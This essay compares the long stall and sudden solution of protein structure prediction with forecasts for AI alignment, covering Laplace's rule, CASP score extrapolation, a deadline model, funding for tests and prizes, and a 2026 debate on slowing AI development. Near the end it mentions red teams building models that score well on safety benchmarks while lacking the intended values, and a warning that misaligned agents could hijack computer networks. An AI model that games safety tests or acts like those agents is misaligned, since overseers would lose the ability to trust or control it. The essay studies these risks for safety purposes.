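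People can tell which earlier work a solution needed only after it has been found. Force fields and special-purpose supercomputers also improved during the decade when prediction accuracy stalled, and AlphaFold 2 needed almost none of that work. Today's alignment tools could turn out to be essential, like the Protein Data Bank, or mostly unnecessary, like the supercomputers.

Biologists also had Anfinsen's evidence that a protein's sequence contains enough information to determine its shape. AI alignment has no equally good evidence that a solution exists, but *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* offers a candidate. Some people worry that no motive designed by humans could keep motivating a system clever enough to understand how it works. The essay's author understands how oxytocin and similar brain chemicals bind people to their families and is still happily married with a child, so a simple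 mechanism can evidently motivate a mind that understands it. However, the author admits to being only weakly attached to evolutionary fitness, which those drives evolved to promote. An AI system that similarly cared about rough substitutes for its developers' goals, and only weakly about the goals themselves, would be misaligned.

### What would forecasting rules have said in 2018?

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of something that has not happened yet. It assumes that success has the same unknown probability every year, and that all values of this probability are equally likely at the start. After n years of failure, the chance of a success within the next m years is

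P = m / (n + m + 1).

Suppose a forecaster in 2018 had estimated the chance of a solution only from the number of years without one, counting from 1972, when Anfinsen won the Nobel Prize. After 46 years of failure, the forecaster would have put the chance of a solution at 2/49, or about 4 per cent, within two years and 12/59, or about 20 per cent, within twelve. Forecasters on Metaculus were soon giving more than 80 per cent for a similar period.

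Extrapolating the CASP scores gives quite different answers. If success means a median of 85 on free modelling targets, the best group in 2018, at just under 60, was about 26 points short.

| Rule applied in 2018 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1972 | An even chance by 2065 |
| Rate in the flat decade before 2012 | Never |
| Average rate from 1994 to 2016, 0.9 points a year | About 2047 |
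| Rate from 2016 to 2018, about 9.5 points a year | About 2021 |

DeepMind passed 85 in 2020. Extrapolating from the most recent rate of progress came closest to predicting this, but that rate was based on only two rounds, and AlQuraishi put little trust in his own similar extrapolation. The same method could easily have failed at another time. Around 2000, when groups were producing the first reasonably accurate models without templates, a forecaster who extended the recent gains would have missed the slowdown that followed.

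Laplace's rule was a poor choice in 2018 because it counts only failures and successes, which left out the best evidence available, the rising scores. The event happening doesn't on its own refute a forecast of 4 per cent, since one such event in 25 should happen.

### The same rule applied to AI alignment

Laplace's rule gives a problem that has gone unsolved for 20 years a 5/26 chance, or about 19 per cent, of being solved in the next five years. But people disagree about when work on AI alignment began.

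| Starting point | Years of failure by 2026 | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960: the mathematician Norbert Wiener warns that a machine's purpose must be the one people really want | 66 | 3% | 7% |
| 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* | 25 | 7% | 16% |
| 2022: many alignment researchers turn to language models | 4 | 29% | 50% |

The five-year figure ranges from 7 to 50 per cent, although the facts are the same in every row. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety and alignment since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. If the next five years add another 10,000, counting person-years instead of calendar years raises the rule's result for the 2001 starting point from 16 to about 50 per cent.

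The rule also needs a definition of success. CASP defined success for proteins, but researchers disagree about how much of AI alignment remains to be solved. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies for keeping AI systems under human control will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, the last few years should hardly count as failures.

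*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is less optimistic and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. That guess allows another rough forecast. If a fraction f of the work is done, and the total amount of work ever done grows by a proportion g each year, the time left is

t = ln(1/f) / ln(1 + g).

If the field grew by 25 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would need another 7 to 10 years, or 4 to 6 if it grew by 50 per cent. The essay therefore calls for more than doubling the field's growth rate. Given when its author expects superintelligence, the work will "very likely not" be finished in time.

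The formula assumes that progress keeps pace with effort, which it did not in structure prediction. In 2010, typical scores on the hardest targets were well below 50 out of 100, so the field looked less than half finished. Yet nearly four fifths of the time between 1972 and AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 had already passed. OpenAI's four-year goal for its Superalignment team was a target, and it is no better a guide to when alignment will be solved.

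### What one case can prove

People who cite AlphaFold often merge three claims: that a long stall doesn't prove a problem is intractable, that a sudden solution can follow a stall, and that we should expect one.

A single case is enough to show that a stalled problem can still be solvable and that the final progress can be fast. In this case, though, scores had begun to rise six years before the finish.

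A forecaster would need to know how often stalled problems are solved suddenly before expecting the same of alignment. AlphaFold can't show how often this happens, because people chose it as an example for its success. Suppose science has 300 stalled problems, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of ever being solved suddenly. The chance of at least one sudden solution is still 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If each problem had a 50 per cent chance, it would be almost 100 per cent. One example is therefore little help in deciding whether sudden solutions are rare or common.

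Other precedents suggest different timelines for alignment. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* takes three from a chart by Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, and estimates how much work each one required. One is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

| Problem | Person-years | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years | Gradual success |
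| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years | Success after enormous government spending |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years | Unsolved |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years | Unfinished |

These figures are very rough, and most of them came from language models that the author asked to research the question. The essay concludes that alignment is harder than steam engine safety but probably easier than Apollo. It also notes that safety work usually means adding one precaution after another and fixing whatever still fails. If AI alignment is like that, it may never have a single breakthrough like AlphaFold, even if it succeeds.

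### Is ready checking the common factor?

Some AI advances since 2025 have been even faster than AlphaFold's. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best system solved about 5 per cent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. But faulty problems can't explain most of the rise. Epoch's corrections affected 42 per cent of the whole FrontierMath collection, and even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would correspond to only about 9 per cent of the sound ones.

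A computer can check answers to these problems automatically. Go has a similar advantage because every game has a winner. Structure prediction had CASP, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as an objective evaluation. AI agents working on alignment have followed the same pattern so far. They made progress on all ten failures that came with a score, but experts rejected their papers on open-ended questions.

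Being able to check answers easily is not enough for fast progress. CASP checked predictions for two decades before scores on the hardest targets rose sharply, and programs still predict most RNA structures badly even though laboratories can measure them. Easy checking isn't strictly necessary either, since language models have become much better at writing prose, which has no set of correct answers to check against. It seems to matter most once a field has enough data and a method that can use them, because developers can then try many changes quickly and see which ones help.

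This suggests progress on AI alignment will be uneven. Failures that developers can measure may disappear quickly, while supervision of systems people can't follow improves slowly or not at all. A falling rate of measured failures would then be a poor predictor of when the whole problem will be solved.

### A problem with a deadline

Protein structure prediction had no deadline. If AlphaFold 2 had arrived in 2030, laboratories would have gone on measuring structures, and some research would have taken longer. But AI alignment may have to be solved before AI systems become so capable that people can't recover from a failure.

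Suppose the yearly chance of solving AI alignment is a, the yearly chance of reaching that level of capability is c, and neither affects the other. If both are small, then

P(alignment first) ≈ a / (a + c).

If a is 5 per cent and c is 15 per cent, alignment comes first a quarter of the time. Doubling a or halving c raises this to 40 per cent. In this simple model, faster safety research and slower capability research can therefore substitute for each other.

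The real chances are unlikely to be constant or independent, since AI agents could speed up both capabilities and alignment research. Capabilities are also usually easier to score than alignment. If sudden progress is more likely when results are easy to check, the AlphaFold precedent suggests that a breakthrough is more likely in capabilities, which could bring the deadline forward. This is the comparison's most worrying implication, and people who cite AlphaFold as grounds for optimism need to address it.

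### What to fund now

The Protein Data Bank is a good argument for funding data collection before anyone knows how to use the data. It existed for decades before a program could learn from it to predict hard targets. But a protein structure measured in 1975 is still useful today, while a collection of flawed AI models may be out of date within a few years. Funders would probably get more lasting value from methods of making and labelling such models that researchers can repeat on each new generation than from any one collection.

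Better tests could also attract effort from outside the field. *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment* notes that competitors for a large prize often together spend two to ten times the prize money. A fair prize needs clear criteria, such as building the cheapest spaceship that can carry three people to 100 kilometres and fly again within two weeks. According to the essay, there is no prospect of similarly clear criteria for AI alignment. This is a reason to fund the slow work of writing criteria, which Moult and his colleagues did for proteins long before prediction methods worked well.

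An alignment test would also have to withstand systems trained to pass it. *Making progress bars for Alignment* announces a short competition for test designers that includes attacking teams. These teams try to build models that score highly on a safety benchmark but clearly lack the values it was supposed to detect. CASP never needed such teams, because a protein can't be trained to pass a test.

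The case for theory is harder to judge. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures without a general theory of folding, and chemists used Mendeleev's periodic table for about fifty years before quantum mechanics explained it. But developers who have to trust an AI system in situations they can't test may need the explanation beforehand. Theory can be a small share of the work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that thermodynamics took up only about 4 per cent of the work on steam engine safety. However, a small group of specialists has worked on P versus NP for 55 years without an answer, so it makes more sense to fund theory as one part of the plan than as the whole plan.

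### How much would slowing down help?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he was responding to AI's growing role in building its own successors and to the Hugging Face attack. He warns that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

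His plan would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek wider international agreement.

Structure prediction showed almost no improvement between 2006 and 2008, but improved enormously between 2018 and 2020. Whether Amodei's estimate is right depends on which of these periods AI alignment now resembles. Work on the failures that automated audits can measure looks more like the later period, since those failures became much rarer during 2025. Work on supervising systems that people can't follow looks more like the earlier one, because Leike's team made little progress on it that year.

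In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence. An extra year or two could help a great deal if the remaining work is mostly careful engineering, but if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, that time could easily pass without anyone finding it.

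In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects the work to take much longer. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, even if AI systems speed up the safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary. They want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

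Anthropic's first concrete commitment is much smaller than either proposal. In a second essay, at the end of November 2026, Amodei promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate and supposes that only six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a dangerous level. Six waiting periods would add at most 84 days, and it would take 26 generations to add a full year. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment and "a first small step", so Anthropic may lengthen it.
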